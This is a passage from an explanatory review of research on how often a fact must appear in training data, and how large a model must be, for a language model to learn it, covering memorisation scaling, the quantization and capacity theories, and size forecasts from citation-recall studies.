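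Models also forget common facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that their billion-parameter model forgot 5.2% of facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, while it learned 8% of those whose subject and answer did so in ten or fewer. Extra exposures can also reduce recall when the training text is narrow. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a billion-parameter Llama model made 100 passes over the same documents after pretraining. Its recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, although it kept getting better at predicting the text.

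Across the models in that study, recall of facts about common entities improved briefly and then declined, while recall of facts about rare entities hardly improved. An entity's frequency in the original pretraining corpus was the best predictor of whether the models learned new facts about it. A model could therefore learn one fact better than another that appeared equally often in the new documents, because it had already learned more about the first fact's subject.

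### Rarer sequences can need fewer exposures

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a case where rare items needed far fewer exposures than common ones, unlike the cases so far, in which rarity only made learning harder. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. Because the sequences were random, the models couldn't use grammar or general knowledge to guess the next digit, and had to memorise it.

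The sequences followed Zipf's law, so the one with rank *k* appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. A sequence counted as memorised when the model predicted at least 90% of its digits correctly. The models memorised the sequences roughly in order of rank, starting with the most common. But the number of exposures each one needed fell as its rank rose. In models with 12 layers,

exposures needed ∝ *k*^(−0.7).

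The time it takes to learn a sequence is the number of exposures needed divided by how often they come:

time to learn ∝ *k*^(−0.7) / *k*^(−1) = *k*^0.3.

A sequence 1,000 times rarer is therefore learned 1,000^0.3, or about 8, times later. If every sequence needed the same number of exposures, it would be learned 1,000 times later. The table gives an example in which a model memorises the tenth most common sequence at step 1,000. That step is invented, but the exposure counts follow from it and the study's batches of 256 sequences.

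| Rank of sequence | Memorised at step | Exposures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 420 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 7,900 | 17 |

Even in a single model, with items of the same length and a single test, no one exposure count holds.

This is because the models got better at memorising as training went on, which Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorization. Rare sequences reach the 90% mark late, when the model stores more from each exposure. If the amount stored per exposure grows as *t*^β, where *t* is the time spent training, the exponents above imply that β = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A model twice as far into training then stores about five times as much from each exposure.

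To test this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, since nothing the model had memorised still applied, but it recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The model needed fewer exposures to memorise new sequences than old ones of the same rank, and the largest one-layer model memorised some after a single exposure. The model had learned something about memorising that did not depend on any particular sequence.

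Further tests on one-layer models suggest where this ability lies. Transformers, the usual design for language models, alternate between attention layers and feedforward layers. Attention layers gather information from earlier in the text, and feedforward layers process it at each position. After the switch, the model had forgotten the original sequences. When Nguyen and colleagues restored its old feedforward layer but kept the new attention layer, the model recalled them at better than chance. The feedforward layer apparently stores the sequences, while the attention layer learns a general way to identify which sequence is in the input.

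### Does the same speed-up happen in language models?

Evidence from language models suggests that they don't get much faster at learning facts over most of training. Chang and colleagues inserted their passages into the training data of OLMo models that had already read about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. The average gain from each exposure was no larger at the later checkpoints. It stayed about the same even when they kept the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters, constant across all three.

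*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the open Pythia models, tested whether the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised passages from its training text. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread evenly over the training run. If the model had stored much more from late exposures, or had forgotten much of what it read early, more of the memorised passages should have come from the end. However, passages that appear many times in the corpus would make any such pattern harder to see.

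The two sets of results are compatible if models improve at memorising mainly at the beginning of training. Nguyen and colleagues' models started untrained, whereas even the earliest OLMo checkpoint in Chang and colleagues' study had been trained on 170 billion tokens. At that checkpoint, the billion-parameter model learned much less steadily than it did later, which suggests that a small model needs to train on a certain amount of text before it can learn facts reliably. Planting invented facts in the first few billion tokens of a language model's training would test this explanation more directly.

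Once a model stops getting faster at memorising, β is zero and the time to learn a fact is again proportional to its rarity. A fact 1,000 times rarer would then take about 1,000 times as long to learn, and forgetting could prevent the model from learning it at all. The factor of 8 from random sequences is therefore unreliable for forecasting when a model will learn facts in ordinary text.

### Larger models learn more from each exposure

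The Pythia models are well suited to studying the effect of model size, because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. In a 2023 case study, their developers repeated the TriviaQA and arithmetic tests of Kandpal, Razeghi and their colleagues at many checkpoints, counting occurrences only in the text used for training up to that point. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly even late in training, however common the names or numbers were. Larger models improved as training went on, and did better on common items. In multiplication, the performance gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the least common tenth widened during training.

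The Pile, then, did not include even the most common of these facts often enough for the smallest models to learn them. Chang and colleagues' experiment helps explain why, since the same passages raised the probability of the right words more in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds also fall with model size, from 4,400 co-occurrences in OLMo-1B to 2,000 in OLMo-7B, though they caution that three models are too few to establish a trend.

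Nguyen and colleagues found the same with random sequences, so better language understanding can't be the only reason larger models learn faster. The exponent was about −0.7 in 12-layer models of every size, but in larger models the pattern extended to rarer sequences. There are several theories about how model size sets the lowest frequency at which a model can learn.

### Wording, spacing and redundancy

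In Chang and colleagues' experiment, ten identical copies of a passage raised the probability of the right words more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at a similar level. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones. The researchers see this as one reason removing duplicates from a corpus tends to help. Larger batches also slowed forgetting.

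Varied wording helped much more in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an already trained model, on twenty invented facts, one after another. After learning the twentieth, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen when the training text repeated a single statement of each fact, and 36.8% when the text presented each fact in varied examples. New material can easily overwrite old when a model is fine-tuned on a few facts, so the difference may be smaller in pretraining.

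Timing repetitions well can also limit forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) adapts a method from flashcard software to models that continue training on new text. It repeats an old example when the model starts to predict that example badly. This recovered knowledge that ordinary continued training had erased, without slowing the learning of new facts. A total count of exposures can't capture this effect, because the same number of reviews helps more when they come at the right time.

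Some passages are easier to memorise than others after the same number of exposures. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested whether GPT-Neo models and GPT-J could reproduce passages of the Pile word for word. He measured each passage's complexity as the number of independent directions its words spread over in another model's representations. A standard website privacy notice scored about 2, and a description of a lakeside town with hippos and crocodiles about 9. Models of every size memorised complex passages less often than simple ones when the passages appeared fewer than ten times, but complexity made almost no difference for passages with 100 to 1,000 copies.

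It is unclear whether redundancy, meaning how far the words in a passage can be predicted from one another, works the same way. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 79% of the passages that Pythia models had memorised were low in redundancy. This would link low redundancy to memorisation only if such passages made up a smaller share of the whole sample. The paper's abstract also concludes the opposite, that more redundant text is more memorable. Both studies concern exact wording, and a model can know where Dante was born without being able to recite any sentence that states it.

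Changing how often a model sees a fact affects how likely it is to learn that fact, but doesn't determine whether the model learns it. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that added documents about particular facts to a model's training text, or removed them, and then resumed training. Adding documents generally promoted learning and removing them generally suppressed it, but the model failed to learn some facts after the additions and learned others despite the removals. *From Data to Knowledge* points out that learning a fact may have no clear yes-or-no definition, so it measures how recall changes with the number of times a model has seen a fact, instead of looking for one critical number.

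## Why would the rarest fact a model learns depend on the model's size?

Larger models learn rarer facts, and two theories predict how fast the threshold frequency should fall as models grow. The quantization model treats knowledge as a long list of separate pieces, which a model learns in order of usefulness until it runs out of room. A later theory treats a model as a store of limited capacity, in which a rare fact competes for space with everything else in the corpus. Both lead to the same formula:

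threshold frequency ∝ *N*^(−(1+*a*)),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* is a small positive number that describes how fast the model's overall prediction error falls with size.

### Learning the most useful things first

A model's loss measures its prediction error as the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. As models grow, their loss falls smoothly along a power law, yet some abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires a great many discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a quantum or not. One quantum might be knowing Dante's birthplace, and another might be knowing how to continue a numbered list.

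Rank the quanta by how often they help to predict a token, with the most used first. Michaud and colleagues assume that these frequencies follow a power law, much like Zipf's:

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(1+*a*)).

Suppose also that each token depends on at most one quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, Δ, on every token that uses it. The best strategy is then to learn the most common quanta first. A model that has learned the first *n* still makes avoidable errors on tokens that need the others, so its excess loss, meaning its loss above that of a model with every quantum, is

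Δ × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …) ∝ *n*^(−*a*).

The exponent drops from 1+*a* to *a* because this is a sum over all the remaining quanta, of which there are many.

Finally, suppose that every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *C*. A model with *N* parameters then has room for *n* = *N*/*C* quanta, so its excess loss is proportional to *N*^(−*a*). The rarest quantum it has learned is number *n*, whose frequency is proportional to *n*^(−(1+*a*)), and therefore to *N*^(−(1+*a*)).

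The table shows what this implies when *a* is 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models. All figures are relative to the smallest model.

| Model size | Quanta learned | Threshold frequency | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/12 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 1/147 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/1,774 | 0.56 |

The largest model has learned a thousand times as many quanta as the smallest, but its excess loss is still more than half the smallest model's, because most of the additional quanta rarely come up. The loss curve looks smooth because it averages over a huge number of small jumps, one for each quantum.

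### When the data runs out first

A model may have room for a quantum but too few examples to learn it from. Suppose that learning any quantum takes τ exposures and that the model trains on *D* tokens. Quantum *k* comes up about *D* × *p*ₖ times, so the last one the model can learn is the one for which *D* × *p*ₙ = τ. The threshold frequency is then

*p*ₙ = τ/*D*.

If τ were 1,000, a model trained on 300 billion tokens could learn anything that appeared at least once every 300 million tokens. (Estimates of τ for real facts vary enormously.) Ten times as much data would lower this frequency threshold tenfold. The number of quanta learned would grow more slowly, as *D*^(1/(1+*a*)), and excess loss would fall as *D*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)).

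In the quantization model, a language model's size and its amount of training data each set a minimum frequency for what it can learn, and its threshold frequency is the higher of the two. Increasing either size or data therefore lowers the threshold only if that factor sets the higher minimum.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a formula that Michaud later derived from this picture against the standard Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens of text, with many passes over the same text. The Chinchilla formula adds one term for model size to another for data, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in every model. In the experiment, extra data lowered the loss more in large models,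 as one would expect if the small ones had little capacity left.

Xu and colleagues then fitted both formulas to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss at 400 million. The typical error was 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.015 for the quantization formula, even though it has one fewer adjustable number. A version with a more flexible transition between the two limits reduced the error to 0.006. These results support the idea that size and data limit a model jointly. But they concern overall loss in small models, and a formula can predict loss well even if knowledge does not come in discrete pieces.

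### Does knowledge come in quanta?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on data designed to suit it. They created 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input named a task and gave 100 binary digits, and the network had to say whether the three digits assigned to that task had an odd or even sum. Each task had an approximate network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. Networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

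The results for language were less clear-cut. The researchers recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. Average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models, but they left out the largest because it did not fit the trend. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which in this theory means that the token depends on several quanta. Even the sudden drops could be noise, since there was only one model of each size.

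They also tried to find the quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated the gradient, which is the list of small changes to the parameters that would most improve that prediction. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that predicting them relies on the same parts of the model. Many groups made sense, such as one in which every token was the next number in a sequence.

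If *a* is 0.083, the size of a group should fall with its rank to the power −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured a power of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. The two figures agree within that uncertainty, but it is more than twice as large as *a* itself, so the measurement could also have agreed with loss curves several times steeper than the models' actual curves. They call the result tentative and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

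Results from board games also count against a sharp cut-off. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns games by playing against itself. The frequencies of positions in its Connect Four games followed Zipf's law, and it judged the most common positions most accurately. Those positions come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate by calculation, so frequency outweighed difficulty. But its error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, whereas the quantization model predicts a jump from low to high error at the last quantum learned. Neumann and Gros suggest that board positions are not independent quanta, which may also be true of many facts.

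### What is worth storing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reached the same law in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* without assuming that all knowledge comes in quanta. They consider an ideal learner that can store at most *M* bits of information about its corpus and uses them to minimize its loss. The corpus is mostly web text, with a small share of facts such as people's birthplaces.

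Suppose that a fact accounts for a share *f* of all the predictions the learner has to make. If loss is measured in bits, storing one bit of the fact improves each of those predictions by one bit, and so lowers the average loss by *f*. The learner could spend that bit on web text instead. Loss on web text typically falls with capacity as

*L*(*M*) = *E* + *A* × *M*^(−*a*),

where *E* is the loss that no model can avoid and *A* is a constant. One more bit therefore lowers it by the slope of this curve, *aA* × *M*^(−(1+*a*)). The slope gets flatter as capacity grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. When facts make up only a small share of the corpus, storing a fact is worthwhile only if

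*f* > *aA* × *M*^(−(1+*a*)).

The right-hand side is the threshold frequency. Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the threshold falls as *N*^(−(1+*a*)), just as in the quantization model.

The two theories agree because, in both, learning the rarest item a model learns reduces the loss by as much as the slope of the loss curve at that model's size. If loss falls as *N*^(−*a*), that slope is proportional to *N*^(−(1+*a*)). An experiment that confirms the exponent therefore supports both theories equally and can't show whether knowledge is discrete.

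Gu and colleagues also proved a theorem about how abruptly the learner should pick up a whole set of facts. Let *r* be the share of the corpus made up of facts, *p* the frequency of each fact within that share, and *H* the number of bits needed to store them all. Let *M*₀ be the capacity at which the slope of the web-text curve has fallen to *rp*/(1 − *r*). If that slope falls steadily, then:

- when *M* ≤ *M*₀, the learner does no better on the facts than guessing;
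- when *M* ≥ *M*₀ + *H*, it knows all of them.

Up to a capacity of *M*₀, the learner does best to use every bit on web text. The next *H* bits all go to the facts, which are equally valuable because they are equally common. Any further capacity goes to web text again. If *H* is small compared with *M*₀, a modest increase in model size takes the learner from storing none of the facts to storing all of them. If the corpus contained only equally common facts, the amount learned would grow in proportion to capacity, without a jump.

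### Biographies mixed with web text

To test this, Gu and colleagues followed the style of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies to write biographies of 320,000 invented people, with five details for each person. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models with the Pythia architecture on 32 billion tokens. They then gave each model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

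Across models with 14 to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose rapidly above 60%. This threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the training text. The table shows accuracy at different shares of biographies for a model with 70 million parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Biographies as a share of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
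| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score about 0.4%, so the model learned essentially nothing when the share was 20% or less. A simple lack of room can't explain this. The five details come to about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, the most that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored, they would fit in about a tenth of the model's 70 million parameters. According to the capacity theory, those parameters were more useful for storing the web text.

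When biographies made up 20% of the corpus, longer training hardly helped. Accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, by which point the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. At a share of 40%, the same model reached 40% accuracy after about 400 exposures. So for facts in a mixed corpus, share can matter much more than the number of exposures. Changing the batch size, which changes the number of biographies per step but not per token, made little difference.

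The amount of training the model needed rose rapidly as the share fell. The researchers fitted a power law to the number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy at shares of 30% and above, then extrapolated it to lower shares. At a share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted.

In a further test, a model with 410 million parameters learned more facts when it trained on biographies of fewer people. When biographies of 1.28 million people made up 20% of its training text, it scored no better than guessing. Discarding 44% of the people and repeating the remaining 720,000 more often to fill the same share raised accuracy to 39.8%, which amounts to the details of about 287,000 people. With 800,000 people, each one appeared only 10% less often than with 720,000, but accuracy fell to 1.2%.

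These experiments show convincingly that a threshold exists, but not that competition for capacity causes it. Chang and colleagues' explanation, that a model forgets a rare fact before seeing it again, also predicts that a model might see a fact 3,000 times and never learn it. But the capacity theory also predicts how the threshold should change with model size.

### How steeply does the threshold fall?

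Gu and colleagues tested that prediction on 10,000 biographies, which made up 1% of the training text. They divided the biographies into 100 groups with very different frequencies. For each model, they checked the groups from most common to rarest and set the threshold at the first one where accuracy fell below 80%.

On a log-log plot, threshold frequency fell along a straight line as model size grew, with a slope of −1.152. The researchers calculated the theory's predicted slope by measuring how loss on the web text fell with model size. This gave *a* ≈ 0.283 and a predicted slope of −1.283.

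They describe the two slopes as close. But 1.152 is about halfway between the prediction and 1, which would be the slope if threshold frequency were inversely proportional to model size. The test therefore supports the general form of the law better than the exact exponent.

The law implies that a model must be *x*^(1/*s*) times larger to learn a fact *x* times rarer, where *s* is the law's slope.

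| How many times rarer the fact is | Growth in model size, predicted slope (1.283) | Growth in model size, fitted slope (1.152) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 36 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 218 | 402 |

Suppose the rarest facts a model with 1 billion parameters can learn appear once in every 10 million tokens. A model would need 6 to 7.4 billion parameters to learn facts that appear once in every 100 million. The difference between the slopes has little effect over this tenfold range of frequencies, but over a thousandfold range it nearly doubles the estimated model size.

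The prediction also depends on the estimate of *a*. With the Pythia figure of 0.083, a fact ten times rarer would need a model 8.4 times larger. The two estimates come from different corpora, and the fitting method probably matters too. Gu and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at an unavoidable loss, while the Pythia figure appears to come from a plain power law fitted to the total loss, which gives a smaller exponent.

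### Thresholds for real facts

For facts about real subjects, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, with Wikipedia page views in place of corpus counts. They tested models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they started with the most viewed subjects and added less and less popular ones until overall accuracy fell below 60%. The number of page views at that point was the model's threshold popularity.

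In each family, the threshold generally fell in a straight line on logarithmic scales as the models grew, although the slope differed between families. The theory predicts this pattern, but the measurement is imprecise. The 60% is an average over every subject above the threshold, so a model can be well below 60% on subjects just above it. Page views are also a poor guide for obscure subjects, and the larger models in a family may have trained on more text.

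When the researchers pooled 30 models from these families and Llama 3, most fell near a single line, and the line predicted the results of OLMo models well. They then used the line in reverse to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. For GPT-4 they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The top of that range is about 40 times the bottom, so a single popularity threshold gives only a very rough estimate of a model's size.

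An experiment with Wikipedia biographies changed the frequencies directly. The researchers continued training a partly trained Pythia model with 410 million parameters on the Pile mixed with biographies of about 275,000 real people. They then added short entries that gave only a person's name, date of birth and occupation, while keeping the total amount of biographical text the same. Doubling how often each fact appeared made the model learn 4 times as many birth dates, and tripling it made the model learn 20 times as many. Such a steep increase would make sense if many of the facts had been just below the threshold. The short entries also state the date more plainly than ordinary prose does, which may account for part of the gain.

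### A threshold for a skill

Gu and colleagues found similar jumps for a skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with their own worked examples. They then mixed varying amounts of this collection into the web text. Accuracy on 1,000 new problems stayed low until the model, or the share of mathematics, was large enough, and then rose sharply.

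The models had learned a method, not just a list of answers. In a typical run, a model saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, yet it solved 60% of problems drawn from the whole set. In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 distinct examples.

This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that models learn to compare countries only when practice sentences are common enough. However, raising the share of OpenWebMath gave the models more of every kind of mathematics, so the other pages may have helped too. The researchers also did not measure how the threshold for a skill falls with model size, so there is no evidence yet that it follows the same power law as the threshold for facts.

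### What the law takes for granted

The quantization model assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters and reduces loss by the same amount when used. If one skill needed ten times as many parameters as another for the same reduction, it would have to come up about ten times as often to be equally worth learning. Nobody knows how many parameters a typical skill takes, so we can't yet use the law to calculate a threshold for one.

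In the capacity theory, a fact's length doesn't affect the threshold. A longer fact takes more bits to store but saves proportionally more loss, so only its frequency matters. A birth date (15 bits) should therefore have the same threshold as a subject of study (less than 7 bits). When biographies made up 40% of the text, the model with 70 million parameters recalled 51% of subjects but only 17% of birth dates. This gap doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because a date counted as correct only if the day, month and year were all right. A model that got each part right 55% of the time, independently, would get about 17% of full dates right, so the scoring alone could explain the gap.

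Both theories also treat pieces of knowledge as independent. Gu and colleagues assume that the web text contains no information about the facts, which is true for facts about invented people but not for facts about real people. A model that has learned that a poet wrote in Tuscan dialect can already predict his birthplace fairly well. Skills may also build on one another, so that a model can't learn a common skill until it has learned a rarer one.

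The size law describes a model that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity. Training often ends well before that point. Michaud and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from the same data, while in their theory extra parameters only add capacity. A larger model may therefore know rarer facts because it learns faster rather than because it can hold more. Another explanation is that learning a rare fact is limited by how well its training signal stands out from the noise.

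Finally, tests on real facts, such as those by Kandpal and colleagues, show accuracy rising gradually with their frequency in the training data, whereas a single threshold would produce a sharp step. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to differ between kinds of knowledge, which would smooth out the step when a test mixes many kinds. Errors in the counts would smooth it further. For real facts, the law is better read as describing how a range of thresholds moves as models grow than as giving one cut-off.

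### Do common skills delay rare ones?

The quantization model also predicts when a model learns each quantum during training. If every quantum needs the same number of exposures, one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. But in *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, and the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one.

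They trace this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, each change is proportional to the gradient. A task that comes up a tenth as often contributes a tenth of the gradient, so the network learns it ten times more slowly, whatever else it is learning. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the changes so that small gradients can still produce large ones. In an extreme version, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradient determines only the direction. The common task then sets the direction for almost every parameter until the network has learned it. After that, the common task's gradient vanishes and the network learns the rare task at full speed.

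The Domino model simplifies this by assuming that skills are learned strictly one after another, each taking the same time, so skill number *n* is learned after a time proportional to *n*. In the quantization model, that time is proportional to 1/*p*ₙ, and so to *n*^(1+*a*).

This matters more when the frequencies are more unequal. With *a* at 0.083, the thousandth skill is learned 1,000 times later than the first in the Domino model and about 1,800 times later in the quantization model. With *a* at 0.283, the figures are 1,000 and about 7,100. The strict sequence also requires each skill to be far more common than the next. In a power law like that of language, the hundredth and hundred-and-first skills differ in frequency by about 1%, so a model would presumably learn them together. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, skills were learned clearly one after another only when frequencies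 fell steeply, and even then only for the first few skills.

Both models give the same size law because both assume that the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size. Their data laws differ: for a network that makes a single pass through its corpus, the threshold frequency falls as *D*^(−(1+*a*)) in the Domino model and as 1/*D* in the other. With *a* at 0.283, ten times as much text would lower the threshold 19-fold instead of tenfold.

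Measurements do not clearly favour either model. For the Chinchilla models, loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.34. From this, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original analysis found a data exponent of 0.28, but a later reanalysis of the same results found 0.37. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the odd-or-even tasks, the exponents for the best settings of Adam tended to lie between the two predictions. Neither model accounts for Nguyen and colleagues' results on random sequences. When the *k*th most common sequence has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, both models predict that the time to learn it is proportional to *k*. The measured time grew only as *k*^0.3, because the networks became better at memorising as they trained.

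## Can frequency forecast the model size at which a fact is learned?

Several researchers have fitted curves that relate how much a model knows to its size, and sometimes to how common the knowledge is. In principle, someone could count how often a fact appears in a corpus and use such a curve to predict the size of model that would learn it. But the researchers fitted their curves after the models had answered the questions, and curves that fit well have given very different predictions beyond the range of models tested.

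### A quintillion parameters

In an early extrapolation, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). They extended the line and found that matching the accuracy of people and of a strong question-answering system would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵, for competitive accuracy on rare questions.

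The BLOOM models differed in size by a factor of about 300, so the line extended far beyond the data. A small error in its slope would therefore greatly change the predicted model size. If accuracy rose 20% faster with each tenfold increase in size, the predicted size would be about 13 times smaller. Other model families and question sets also gave huge sizes, but different ones.

The target was also demanding, because both the people and the question-answering system had text to consult, while BLOOM had to rely on memory.

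The main weakness is that the line shows only the effect of making BLOOM larger, because the BLOOM models all learned from the same corpus in much the same way. Later developers also trained on far more text, filtered it differently and taught models to reason before answering. A fact with 50 relevant documents in BLOOM's corpus might have 500 in a corpus ten times the size. BLOOM also spread its parameters over dozens of languages, although the questions were all in English.

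Later models have done well on rare facts with far fewer than 10¹⁸ parameters. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages. Google has not disclosed the model's size, but the largest open model in the studies below, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1/600,000 of 10¹⁸. Kandpal and colleagues asked different questions, so these results can't show exactly how far off the line was.

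### Recalling academic papers

A fit that includes frequency and covers several model families is a better basis for a forecast. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue of research, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The researchers used these counts as a proxy for frequency because they had no access to the models' training data.

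The models produced 8,913 references. An automatic checker, SourceVerify, searched for each one and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the real record, adding to its score for matches and subtracting for contradictions. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The product of the two scores is the reference's quality, from 0 to 1. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings, and in every disagreement it had failed to confirm a real paper. These agreement figures exclude Smith's ratings because he is a co-founder of SourceVerify.

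The main fit used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. All are dense models, which use every parameter on every token. The result was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The coefficients only make sense if *P* is in billions.

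Suppose a topic has 100,000 works. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the sum in brackets is 1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 5 − 5.19, or about −1.55, which gives a quality of 0.17. For a model with 405 billion, the quality is 0.72. The table shows the formula's results for other topics.

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
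| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The formula also predicts the model size needed to reach a quality of 0.5, which is about 22 billion parameters for energy and 1.1 trillion for rural school dropout.

Model size accounts for 42% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and the number of works accounts for another 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith on every one of the 24 topics, apparently using a common surname when it had nothing to recall. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, averaged 0.36, only slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B.

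The models left out of the fit provide a rough test of the formula. Many of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The table compares their average scores with the scores the formula gives for their total number of parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Average from formula | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.82 | 0.85 |
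| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The formula worked for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its predictions were far too high for the other two models. Smith and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models generally do worse than dense models of the same total size.

Even DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, or at most about 35 trillion after allowing for rounding. The result is also sensitive to the coefficient for size. Lowering it by one standard error, from 1.48 to 1.39, raises the 33 trillion figure to about 66 trillion if nothing else changes.

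The shape of the curve affects the forecast even more. For a topic with 1,000 works, the formula gives 0.02 at the size of the smallest BLOOM model, 0.38 at the size of the largest, and 0.90 at about 11 trillion parameters. A straight line through the first two points would not reach 0.90 until about 620 trillion. If accuracy on rare quiz questions also follows an S-curve, a straight line fitted to its lower part would overestimate the required size too.

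### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain their formula in terms of a signal that must stand out from noise. They treat each concept as a direction in the model's *N*-dimensional internal space. A model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so this interference weakens as *N* grows.

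The signal is how strongly training has stored the concept. Smith and colleagues assume that it rises as a power of the concept's frequency, *f*^*b*. The model then recalls the concept if

*f*^*b* > 1/√*N*.

They also assume that *N* rises as a power of the number of parameters. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the sum of a term for frequency and a term for model size, as in the formula.

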